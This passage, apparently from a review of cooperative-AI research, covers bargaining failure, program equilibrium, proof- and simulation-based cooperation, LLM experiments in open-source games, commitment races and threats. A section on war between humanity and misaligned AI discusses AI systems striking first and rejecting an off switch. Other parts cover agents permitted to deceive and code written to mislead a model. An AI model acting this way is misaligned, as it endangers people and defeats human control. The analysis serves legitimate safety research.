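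If A insists on the Nash solution and B on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, their demands add up to 105 units. They disagree about only 5 units, but if neither gives way, they may lose 40 in a fight. Each side also bases its demand on a respectable principle and may mistake the other's demand for greed.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when learning agents trained to different standards meet. It mainly contrasted agents trained to maximise the total reward with agents trained to accept a lower total if the rewards were more equal. It did not compare the Nash solution with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The agents learned by trial and error in small games and then met agents from separate training runs.

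In one of these games, two players move around a grid with two kinds of coins. They can collect joint coins only by moving onto them together. The other coins are coloured, and each player can collect only those of its own colour. The total reward is highest if the players always go for the joint coins, but one player benefits more from these. An agent that cares about equality would therefore sometimes let the disadvantaged player take a coin of its own colour.

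In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents from separate training runs typically cooperated. In the bargaining games, separately trained pairs with the same standard of fairness did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs with different standards did much worse. In the coin game, some agents also punished the other player for following a different standard, which they treated as cheating.

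Stastny and colleagues then built agents with a list of acceptable standards. Such an agent switches to another standard on its list when it notices that the other player is following a different one, and punishes only real cheating. In the simpler bargaining game, these agents failed to coordinate only if their lists had no standard in common. But a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn agent's standard. This gives each developer some reason to build a stubborn agent, although two stubborn agents with different standards again fail to coordinate. The flexible agents also had an easier task than a real negotiator would, because they knew each other's rewards and the researchers had written their lists for them.

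### Can advanced AI escape by disclosing more?

In the example with the hidden strength, AI systems that can inspect each other's code might be able to avoid the fight. If a strong A can prove its strength, B offers it 60 and they don't fight. If A stays silent, B infers that A is ordinary and offers 30. With many levels of strength, the strongest reveal theirs first, the next strongest then have nothing to gain from silence, and so on through the lower levels. Economists call this process unravelling.

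But B offers a strong A only 60, the same amount A could get by fighting. A therefore gains nothing from the proof, and if the proof costs it anything, it will prefer to stay silent and fight. Being able to prove one's strength can also be a disadvantage. Suppose A has a 50 percent chance of being strong. If A cannot prove anything, B offers 60 to be safe, whether or not A is strong. If a strong A can prove its strength, it still gets 60, but an ordinary A gets only 30, because B infers from its silence that it is not strong. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in a general model where the other party would use the information to bargain harder. Having the evidence makes a party worse off in some equilibria, though not always.

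Agents can also miss a deal because proving their strength would expose a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that may have a strong army and has a weak point in one of two places. Its rival won't guess where to launch a sneak attack, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. Inspectors could confirm that the army is strong, but they would also find the weak point, so the country refuses inspection. If the rival thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer, and the two go to war whenever the army is strong.

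DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure as a solution. Each agent delegates its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can respond to the other agents' devices before it reveals anything. In the 100-unit example, A's device could be set to reveal A's strength only if B's device is bound to offer 65 units to a strong A and not to exploit anything else it learns. Otherwise, A's device reveals nothing and punishes B.

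The researchers prove that, with such devices, any result the agents could achieve together can arise in equilibrium, as long as it gives each agent at least as much as it could get if the others withheld their information and punished it. These results include deals that waste nothing. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule them out, because it assumes that nobody can check what the parties claim about themselves. If the devices can verify the information, the rules don't have to reward anyone for being honest.

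Two AI systems could put copies of themselves into a sealed digital box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what both sides agreed to share. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes its contents. But DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither current AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough for this. An agent would have to prove that the code it has shown is the code that controls it. Two neural networks from different developers might also be unable to read each other's commitments. The developers may need to work together on this in advance. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* examines that problem for bargaining failures in general.

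When power is shifting, the parties need credible promises rather than more information. Clifton mentions that two AI systems could build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But a rising power must also convince the other side that its promise is binding. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) analyses contracts offered by a party that alone knows how firmly it can bind itself. Under standard assumptions about how the other party interprets its offers, it earns only what a party with the least such power would earn if everyone knew its type. A rising A that can keep its word but cannot prove it may be in much the same position.

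Timing could also prevent a deal. Clifton notes that AI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. Even once they can, a system that spends time making itself transparent may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Better engineering may also not be enough to make very complex systems transparent, if the only way to find out how willing one is to fight is to run simulations of it that take a lot of computation.

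Disclosure helps least when agents have different standards of fairness. A and B could read every line of each other's code and still disagree about whether A should get 45 or 50. The theorem on conditional disclosure doesn't settle this, since both splits satisfy its conditions. Agents that commit to demands before they know the other side's may then find them incompatible, even if each can prove its own demand.

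### War between AI and humanity

Goldstein applies the same model to a possible war between humanity and AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. In the terms used so far, the conflicting goals would be a control failure, and the war would be a cooperation failure on top of it. He assumes that the AI systems are roughly as powerful as humanity. If they were vastly stronger, they would lose almost nothing by fighting and so would have little reason to bargain.

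Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. Suppose both sides in the 100-unit example believe they have a 75 percent chance of winning. Each then expects 0.75 × 100 − 20 = 55 from a fight, and no split of 100 units can give both of them that much. If fighting takes 20 units from each side, no acceptable deal is left once the two estimates add up to more than 140 percent. He argues that such disagreement is especially likely here because a benchmark score is weak evidence of the odds of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars between people and AI to learn from.

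He acknowledges that this only shows the outcome is hard to predict. If it is equally hard for both sides, they might still arrive at similar odds. He answers that people and AI systems may analyse the same evidence in very different ways, and that people may be overconfident. Some people may never take AI systems seriously as opponents, and would in effect put their own chance of winning at 100 percent. Both claims are plausible, but they are predictions about systems that do not exist yet.

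The argument from shifting power depends less on how well either side judges the odds. Humanity would be in B's position, facing a rival that grows stronger with more data and computing power and may learn to improve itself. Either humanity attacks while it still can, or the AI systems foresee this and attack first. Neither side can safely make some of the obvious compromises because, as with the hill, they would shift the balance of power. Agreeing to have an off switch would weaken the AI systems, and allowing them to improve themselves even a little would strengthen them.

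Goldstein also worries that the two sides would find it hard to keep a war limited. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human armies have often relied on obvious dividing lines, such as rivers or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, to judge whether the other side would hold back. AI systems may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

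*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that powerful agents with clashing goals very often cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. It relies partly on examples from nature and says there is no reason to expect anything different between people and AI. This fits Fearon's observation that a better deal than fighting usually exists. However, long-standing rivalries in nature are a poor guide to a rival whose strength might increase many times over in a few years. The post's argument is stronger if AI capabilities grow gradually, because the two sides can then adjust their arrangements.

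The model also has only two sides. Goldstein suggests that AI systems could form their own government or, without one, fight civil wars inside human states. But if AI systems have different goals, or if some are loyal to their principals, people would have allies among them. The war might then be between two coalitions, each including both people and AI systems.

Goldstein's proposals include better measurement of AI capabilities, trade between people and AI systems, a territory for AI systems and a limit on how capable they can become. Some of these work against each other, because property and territory would give AI systems more to fight with as well as more to lose in a war. The limit on capabilities addresses the shift in power most directly, but people would have to adopt it before AI systems are powerful enough to resist, since after that they would have to bargain over the limit too.

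## How can commitment and transparency make cooperation possible?

Some deals in the previous section failed because one side, such as a power about to grow stronger, could not make a credible promise. AI systems may be able to make such promises because others can in principle read or run their code before dealing with them.

### Why a bare promise is not enough

With the payoffs used so far, each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The problem is easier to see when B moves first, after A has promised to cooperate if B does. Once B has cooperated, A gets 3 by keeping the promise and 5 by breaking it, so A will break it. Because B can foresee this, it expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it defects.

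Game theorists explain the fault in A's promise using subgame perfection. A subgame is what remains of a game after some of the moves. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' plans also form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. A's plan to cooperate fails this test because cooperating is not A's best response once B has moved. If both move at the same time, the promise is still not credible, because defecting is better for A whatever B does.

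People don't always behave this way. The Effective Altruism Foundation's version of Clifton's research agenda cites experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People typically refuse unfair splits, even though a small share is better than nothing. Agents that meet repeatedly can also build a reputation for keeping their word. AI systems may be at a disadvantage here because they lack the signals people evolved to show their intentions, such as visible anger.

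A deposit can replace reputation. Suppose A leaves 2.5 with a third party, which returns it only if A keeps its promise. Cheating now earns A 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 it gets by cooperating, so B can safely cooperate. Any deposit above 2 works, because 2 is what A would gain by cheating. A gets the deposit back and ends up with 3 instead of 1. But the promise has to be conditional. If A bound itself to cooperate whatever B did, B would defect and get 5. (A deposit that A loses unless it carries out a threat makes the threat credible in the same way.)

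Parties can also bind themselves in small steps. Conitzer and Oesterheld compare this to nuclear disarmament, in which neither side wants to scrap most of its warheads before the other has scrapped any. In a game, players take turns permanently giving up some of their options, and each checks the other's last step before taking its own. For software, a step could be a new line of code that rules out certain behaviour. The players have to arrange the steps so that neither gains by stopping halfway, which is not always possible.

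### Programs that read each other

If A and B make conditional promises at the same time, their promises refer to each other. When both say "I will cooperate if you do", they keep their word if both cooperate, but also if both defect, so the promises alone don't determine what will happen.

Computer programs can make such promises precise. In a program game, also called an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses an action on the player's behalf. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004, but McAfee (in 1984) and Howard (in 1988) had already described the simplest program that achieves cooperation.

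That program compares the other program's code with its own, cooperating if the two are identical and defecting otherwise. When both players submit it, each gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so B has no reason to switch. The players can therefore cooperate in a game they play only once.

However, the two texts have to match character for character. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a single comment, which doesn't change what a program does, is enough to end the cooperation. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld gives the example of a developer who writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". This is the same rule in a different order, but the two versions defect against each other. Developers can agree on one text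 beforehand, but those who work separately will hardly ever write the same code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

Looking for telltale words in the code works no better. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs did this. As he remembers it, the winning program contained those words but defected anyway.

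Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can produce many results besides mutual cooperation. Suppose the players submit programs under which A always cooperates and B cooperates 60 percent of the time, and each program defects if the other player has submitted anything else. A gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average, and B gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. A would like to cooperate less often, but if it changes its program, B's program will defect and A will get at most 1. Transparency therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee that it will be fair, and the players still have to settle on one of many equilibria. Oesterheld told Filan that he has "very mixed feelings" about such results for this reason.

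### Cooperation by proof

To cooperate with programs written differently, a program has to consider what their code does. The obvious method is to run the other program and copy its choice, but if both programs do this, neither ever returns an answer, because A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on.

Barasz and colleagues let programs search for mathematical proofs about each other instead. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, FairBot cannot cooperate with a defector. The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each looks for a proof about a program that is itself looking for a proof, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect.

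In fact, both cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a proof system can show that a certain statement would be true if the system could prove it. According to the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. One might think that the condition holds for every statement, since whatever we can prove should be true. But a consistent proof system cannot vouch for all its own proofs in this way, so the condition is a real restriction. For two FairBots, the argument runs as follows:

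1. Take the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If a proof of this statement exists, both programs will find it. Each will then cooperate, because the proof shows that the other will.
3. Step 2 follows from the code alone. The proof system can therefore show that the statement would be true if it were provable.
4. By Löb's theorem, the statement is provable. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

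The original theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program has to stop searching for one at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extends the result to limited searches. The two programs can be written in different programming languages and have different limits, as long as both limits are high enough.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which gives it a payoff of 3 when defecting would have given it 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which adds a second condition for cooperating: it must also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

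This is not always an advantage. As Oesterheld explained to Filan, a program that looks naive may be part of a test. Its designer could randomly submit either a program that always cooperates or one that cooperates only with programs that don't exploit the first kind. An opponent that exploits programs that always cooperate then loses cooperation when it meets the second kind.

### When the kinder program defects

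*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares two rules for programs that search for proofs up to a certain length. Under the first, a program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Under the second, it defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, which is FairBot's rule with a limited search.

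A program with the "cooperate unless" rule never defects against a cooperator. But if its search is long enough, it defects against its own copy, while a program with the "defect unless" rule cooperates with its own copy. Löb's theorem explains both results. Under "cooperate unless", a proof that both copies defect would make both defect, so by the same argument as before, such a proof exists, and both copies find it and defect. Of around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty who were shown the "defect unless" case, around 95 percent wrongly guessed, after about five minutes of discussion, that the program would defect against itself.

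A "cooperate unless" program's behavior also depends on how long a proof it can search for. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates even with a constant defector, because no proof that its opponent will defect is that short. It finds the proof and defects if the limit is a billion characters. Two copies of the program also cooperate with each other when their searches are too short to find a proof, but defect when the searches get longer. More reasoning power makes both copies worse off, as it did for the players who reasoned backwards from the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

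Others can partly read the rules of companies and governments. Critch and colleagues suggest that such institutions should first adopt policies that make them cooperate once they know the other side will, and only then become transparent. Two institutions may get along mainly because neither knows enough about the other to expect it to defect. If they become transparent without such policies, each may find reasons to expect defection, and that expectation can be self-fulfilling.

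The researchers could not work out every case. They conjecture that when the two rules meet, the "defect unless" program defects and the "cooperate unless" program cooperates, but have no proof. This difficulty is also a problem for program equilibrium, which assumes that designers choose the best program given the other side's program. Designers can hardly do this if they cannot predict the result of a single game between two short programs.

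### Cooperation by simulation

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way to avoid the infinite loop without any proofs. His program does one of two things:

- With a small probability e, it cooperates without looking at the other program.
- Otherwise, it runs the other program against itself and copies the result.

Suppose both players submit this program with e set to 1 percent. A's program has a 1 percent chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it simulates B's program, which follows the same rule and may simulate A's program in turn. This chain of simulations continues until a program cooperates immediately. The chance that 500 programs in a row don't is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 percent, and the chance that the chain never ends is zero. On average, the chain has (1 − e)/e = 99 simulations. The last program cooperates, the one before it copies this,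 and so on back to A's program. The same happens on B's side, so both players always cooperate and get 3.

Now suppose B submits a program that always defects. With probability e, A's program cooperates without looking and B gets 5. Otherwise, A's program sees the defection in its simulation and defects too, which gives B only 1. B's average payoff is

5e + 1 × (1 − e) = 1 + 4e.

This is less than 3 whenever e is below 1/2, and when e is 1 percent it is 1.04. A program that defects occasionally is harder to deter. If e is 40 percent, for example, B can earn about 3.02 by defecting one time in six. With these payoffs, no program can earn more than 3 if e is at most 1/3.

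Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. In his program, simulations replace the earlier rounds. A smaller e gives a defector less to gain, but halving e roughly doubles the running time. In the conversation with Filan, Oesterheld suggested that a program could save time by recognising the pattern in the other program's code and skipping to the result.

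Simulation programs and proof programs can also cooperate with each other, as Oesterheld discusses in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Suppose a proof program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will too". This is easy to prove about a simulation program, which either cooperates anyway or copies the other program's action. Both programs therefore cooperate.

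| Program | Against a reworded version of itself | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-only program | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Simulation program (e = 1%) | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects 99% of the time |

The method runs into trouble with three players because each program has to simulate two others, so if e is small, new simulations start faster than old ones stop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that the simulations stop together. The programs can then achieve the same wide range of results as Tennenholtz's.

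Programs that simulate each other can achieve less without shared random numbers. Suppose one of three players, Alice, submits a program that occasionally defects. The other two players' programs simulate hers with different random numbers, so one may detect a defection while the other does not. If it takes both programs to punish her, she may go unpunished.

### Cooperation between similar agents

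Some philosophers think that similar agents can cooperate without reading each other's code or making binding commitments. In the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport argued that two players should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each knows that the other is rational. In Howard's account of the argument, quoted by Barasz and colleagues, the players are like two good students who get the same answer to the same sum. A player who cooperates can therefore expect the other to cooperate too. Douglas Hofstadter later called this reasoning superrationality.

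This is the same evidential reasoning that an agent can use when it faces its own copy. Supporters of causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes, reject it here too. Evidential reasoners reply that they get a payoff of 3 against each other, while causal reasoners get only 1. Supporters of causal decision theory can answer that the cooperators did well because their partners cooperated, and that anyone in their place would have done even better by defecting.

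The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem. A player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Causal reasoners take both boxes because their choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Evidential reasoners take only the closed box because players who do so nearly always find the million. By their calculation, this is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

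Even on the evidential view, cooperating is worthwhile with these payoffs only if the chance of a matching choice is at least 71 percent, and it is unclear how similar two agents must be to reach that level. Two people rarely have grounds for estimating this chance. Two instances of the same language model share their weights, but their principals may have given them different instructions, which could lead them to choose differently. Training also matters. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work in which one common learning method produced agents that behaved more like causal reasoners, and other work describing methods that lead to evidential behaviour.

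Transparent programs largely avoid the philosophical dispute. The copy-only program does no reasoning about decisions, and a designer who submits it causally affects what the other program does, because the other program reads its code. Even a causal reasoner can therefore see that submitting it is a good choice if the other player has submitted it too.

Transparency can also be partial, with each agent learning only how similar the other is to itself. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld mentions results showing that, under some conditions, this leads only to good equilibria. Agents would also have to disclose much less than under full transparency.

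### What language models do in these games

A 2024 dataset by Oesterheld and co-authors tests language models on Newcomb-like problems. Some of its questions have clear answers, while decision theorists disagree about others. Models that did better on the clear questions tended to favour the evidential answer to the disputed ones. But a model that favours cooperating with its copy in a questionnaire may not do so in a real negotiation.

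Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models can read and write strategic programs. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell only to about 84 percent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with random strings, so the model was not just relying on familiar names. Models made more mistakes on programs that make random choices.

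These results come from models that are no longer the most capable, so newer ones may well do better. However, the task is easier than playing a program game. A constant cooperator doesn't read anyone's code, so the models never had to predict a program that was also predicting them.

The researchers then had instances of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, play against each other. Each agent wrote a Python program that played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and could read the opponent's program while it ran. The agents then saw each other's code and the results, and wrote new programs, ten times in all. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff. They told others to also avoid deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and left a third group free to deceive whenever it helped.

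All the agents tended to do best against the cooperative ones. The cooperative agents suffered only moderate losses against opponents that tried to exploit them. In a simulation of how a mixed population would change if successful types spread, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable. In a second game, however, in which players collect coins on a grid, the agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced both other types.

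It is doubtful whether these agents cooperated because they could read each other's code. Their programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first of the ten versions and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple rules like tit for tat, which work without transparency because the game has several rounds. These rules also appear often in the text that language models learn from. An experiment with a single round would be a better test, because the players could not reward or punish earlier moves.

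*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* suggests a practical use for language models. They can read another agent's program and roughly judge what it will do, without the precise logic that formal proofs require. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), written at about the same time, also uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code. These judgements can be wrong, though, and an opponent can write code to mislead the model.

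### What stands in the way of real use

The programs in these theorems are a few lines long, while the behaviour of a language model depends on billions of numbers. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* warns that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. FairBot would then find no proof and defect, even if the network was going to cooperate.

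Simulation requires a copy of the network that the other side can run, though nobody has to understand how the network works. Companies have good reasons not to hand over their models, which are expensive to train and may reveal secrets. Trading firms, for example, don't want competitors to know how their programs work. The other side may see the instructions a model received, but not its weights. Simulation can also be slow. If a negotiation takes a model one minute and e is 1 percent, a chain of 99 simulations adds more than an hour and a half.

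A more modest option is to let a language model write a short program and give that program control over one decision. Two charitable funds could each use a payment program that donates to climate causes only if the other fund's program does the same. Each fund could check the other's few lines of code without knowing anything about the model that wrote them. This only works for decisions that a short program can make, which excludes most open-ended negotiations.

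Even when both sides can understand the code, each has to know that the other is running it. In a thought experiment from the Effective Altruism Foundation's text, two robots play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. They exchange source code, and both programs return "cooperate". But a robot can still press the other button unless something ensures that its arm obeys its program. Similarly, a fund could publish a program that makes the promised payments and still move the money through another account.

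Cryptography may let a company prove a fact about its program while keeping the code secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But such a proof covers only what happens inside the computer. Someone still has to check that the program controls the bank account or robot arm in question, and that the company cannot replace the program after the other side has committed itself.

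Timing may also matter. The same agenda asks whether AI systems that are becoming harder to understand would want to make commitments early, while others can still check them. Such a system would have a reason to commit before it knows much about the agents it will later deal with.

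## How can commitment lead to threats and conflict?

Binding promises let two sides reach deals they would otherwise miss, but either side can also bind itself to an unreasonable demand. The economist Thomas Schelling argued around 1960 that bargainers can strengthen their position by giving up options.

Suppose A and B dispute 100 units and can each expect 30 from a fight. If A merely announces that it will fight unless it gets 60, B has no reason to believe it, because A would rather accept 50 than fight. But if A has made it impossible for itself to accept less than 60, B can only choose between 40 and a fight worth 30. B then does better by giving way, so A gains from having limited its own options.

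### When it pays to lead

Game theorists study this advantage with leadership games, in which one player (the leader) commits to a strategy and the other (the follower) sees it and chooses the best reply. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that leading is never a disadvantage compared with choosing at the same time. Leaving aside games with ties between the follower's replies, the leader gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

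The theorem requires that the leader be able to commit to choosing at random. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock loses to paper, but one who commits to playing each option with probability one third loses nothing by announcing it. The follower must see the commitment, be unable to undo it, and reply in its own interest. A driver who throws out the steering wheel gains nothing if the other driver doesn't see it. The game must have only two players, because most of the conclusions fail with three or more.

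Often the leader picks the existing equilibrium it likes best rather than creating a new result. According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), this is true in all but some special two-player games whenever the leader's best commitment is a single fixed action. For example, if A demands 60 and B settles for 40, neither gains by changing its demand alone. But B would also prefer to be the leader.

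### When both sides demand 60

Suppose A and B each lock in a demand of either 60 or 40 without knowing what the other has chosen. If both demand 60, they fight and get 30 each on average. If one demands 60 and the other 40, both get what they asked for. If both demand 40, they share the remaining 20 equally and get 50 each.

| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 60** | 30, 30 | 60, 40 |
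| **A demands 40** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

This is a game of Chicken in which demanding 60 is the equivalent of driving straight on. Like the drivers' version, it has two equilibria in which one side gives way, but the game does not determine which side that is.

In the third equilibrium, both sides choose at random. If B demands 60 with probability p, A expects 30p + 60(1 − p) from demanding 60 and 40p + 50(1 − p) from demanding 40. These are equal when p is 1/2. Each side therefore demands 60 half the time, and a quarter of all encounters end in a fight. Each side gets 45 on average, but would get 50 if both always demanded 40.

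A more destructive fight would make both sides more careful. If each side lost 40 in a fight instead of 20, each would demand 60 only a quarter of the time, and they would fight in one encounter out of sixteen. But this assumes that both sides consider the losses from a fight before they commit to a demand.

### The race to commit

A side that can bind itself first doesn't need to choose at random. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what may happen when several agents realise this and care only about the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent makes a threat whenever it expects the victim to give in without retaliating. It also gives in to credible threats, even if the other side created the danger on purpose. When two of these agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

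An agent commits "first" in the relevant sense if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, whatever their order in time, so knowing too much can be a disadvantage. Suppose A can either lock in a demand of 60 now or investigate B first, and B will certainly have locked in 60 by the time A has finished. Investigating leaves A with 40. If A locks in 60 now, it gets 30 if B has already done the same, and 60 if B has not, because B will then see A's commitment and adapt. Locking in now is better on average unless the chance that B has already committed is above two in three. But B can reason in the same way, and if both lock in 60 as a result, they end up in conflict.

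Working out what another agent will do can be as risky as observing it. An agent that reasons carefully may conclude that the other has already committed, which gives it a reason to back down. So each agent has a reason to commit while it still knows little, even though they would be better off if they all learned more first. Kokotajlo compares the situation to a game in which all the players would gain by waiting, but each gains by stopping a little earlier than the others.

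In his example of how this could go wrong, two AI systems bind themselves early on to punish bullies severely. One treats any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other treats any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as bullying. The two solutions were only 5 units apart in the earlier example. Years later the systems meet and fight an all-out war, although both commitments were meant only for self-protection.

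Two AI systems can also commit to incompatible demands without disagreeing on principle. In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource. If verifying what the other side has done takes time, both may lock in their demands before either discovers the conflict.

### Would capable agents avoid the race?

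Kokotajlo is not certain that this is a big problem. One objection is that people seldom end up in costly fights over threats, so AI systems may not either. He replies that people cannot bind themselves at will. A friend of his, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She had no way of committing herself to the threat, but an AI system might be able to commit itself by changing its own code. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against than people, and so have less to fear from making threats.

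Kokotajlo also hopes that capable systems would recognize the trap, but the pressure to commit early could affect a system before it has learned enough to recognize it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally argued that an agent could resist the other side's influence by not simulating it before committing. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, and the post now claims only that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating.

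Agents could try to avoid this by waiting to commit, but one that waits alone may find that the other has locked in 60. The parties could instead agree on a trial period during which anyone can withdraw a commitment. If both announce 60, they see the clash before it binds them. But each then has a reason to hold out until the last moment in the hope that the other will withdraw, so they are playing Chicken again. A trial period also doesn't help if one party secretly bound itself beforehand.

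Conditional commitments are more promising. In a proposal from the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda, each side commits to fighting only if the other rejects a particular split. Each side expects 45 from choosing its demand at random, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 45, such as 50–50. According to the agenda, this is brittle because the two sides still fight if they specify different splits. They could instead commit to a bargaining procedure, such as taking turns to make offers, but then they have to agree on the procedure.

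An agent could also leave its policy open to revision so that it can correct mistakes, such as underestimating how bad a fight would be. But if A will reconsider whenever it learns that B has locked in 60, A's own commitment will not influence B. A therefore has to decide in advance, when it knows least, which discoveries would justify a revision. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that hasty commitments could rule out better arrangements, such as surrogate goals, which divert threats towards something the target does not really value.

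### What makes a threat work

Suppose A and B have settled on 50 units each, and A then threatens to attack unless B hands over 15. If B refuses, A would get 30 by attacking but keep 50 by doing nothing. The threat is not credible, for the same reason that a bare promise to cooperate was not credible in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both are rational and meet only once, B should ignore the threat.

A can make the threat credible by building a reputation for carrying out threats, or by binding itself. It doesn't have to make the attack certain. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a study of automated nuclear threats, retells Schelling's example of two mountain climbers tied together. If one threatens to jump unless the other gives in, the threat is hard to believe because both would die. But if the first climber moves closer to the edge, a fatal slip becomes more likely, and the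 other may give in to end the risk. In the same way, if A will attack with probability c after a refusal, B expects 50 − 20c from refusing and 35 from paying, so B pays if c is above 75 percent.

Now suppose A can bind itself completely, and B can adopt a policy of never paying.

| | B pays if threatened | B never pays |
|---|---|---|
| **A binds itself to attack unless B pays** | 65, 35 | 30, 30 |
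| **A makes no threat** | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

In one equilibrium A makes the threat and B pays, and in another B never pays and A makes no threat. If B visibly commits first to never paying, A would get 30 by threatening and 50 by doing nothing, so it makes no threat and B loses nothing by committing. Even if A is unsure whether B will refuse, threatening is worthwhile only if A thinks the chance that B will pay is above 4/7, or about 57 percent.

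If A has already bound itself when B announces the policy, the announcement can't change what A does. B then gets 30 by refusing and 35 by paying. Refusing may still be worthwhile if the two will meet again, because it leaves B only 5 worse off than paying this time, and each later payment would take another 15 from B. The policy also fails against a threatener who doesn't know about it, or a spiteful one who likes carrying out threats.

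### Extortion and deterrence

Ignoring every threat would be reckless, because some threats only protect what the threatener already has. Suppose A binds itself to attack if B seizes 15 of A's units. This is deterrence, and B can keep its own 50 units by leaving A alone. In extortion, B loses something even if it leaves A alone.

Political scientists make a similar distinction between deterring a target from acting and compelling it to act. Schwartz and Horowitz write that compelling is generally harder because everyone can see that the target gave in, which leaders find embarrassing. The 100-unit example suggests another reason, which is that compelling takes a more credible threat. If B seizes the 15 units, it gets 65 if A does nothing and 30 if A attacks, so B holds back if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 43 percent. To extort the same 15 units from B, A must convince B that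 the chance of an attack is at least 75 percent.

B would like to respect deterrence and refuse extortion, but the difference between them depends on who is entitled to the 15 units. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO responds with missiles or aircraft. One could call this deterrence, because NATO has not acted yet, or an attempt to compel NATO to abandon its existing promise to defend its members. Two agents that refuse extortion and make only deterrent threats may still fight if they disagree about what belongs to whom.

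### Perimeter and the human veto

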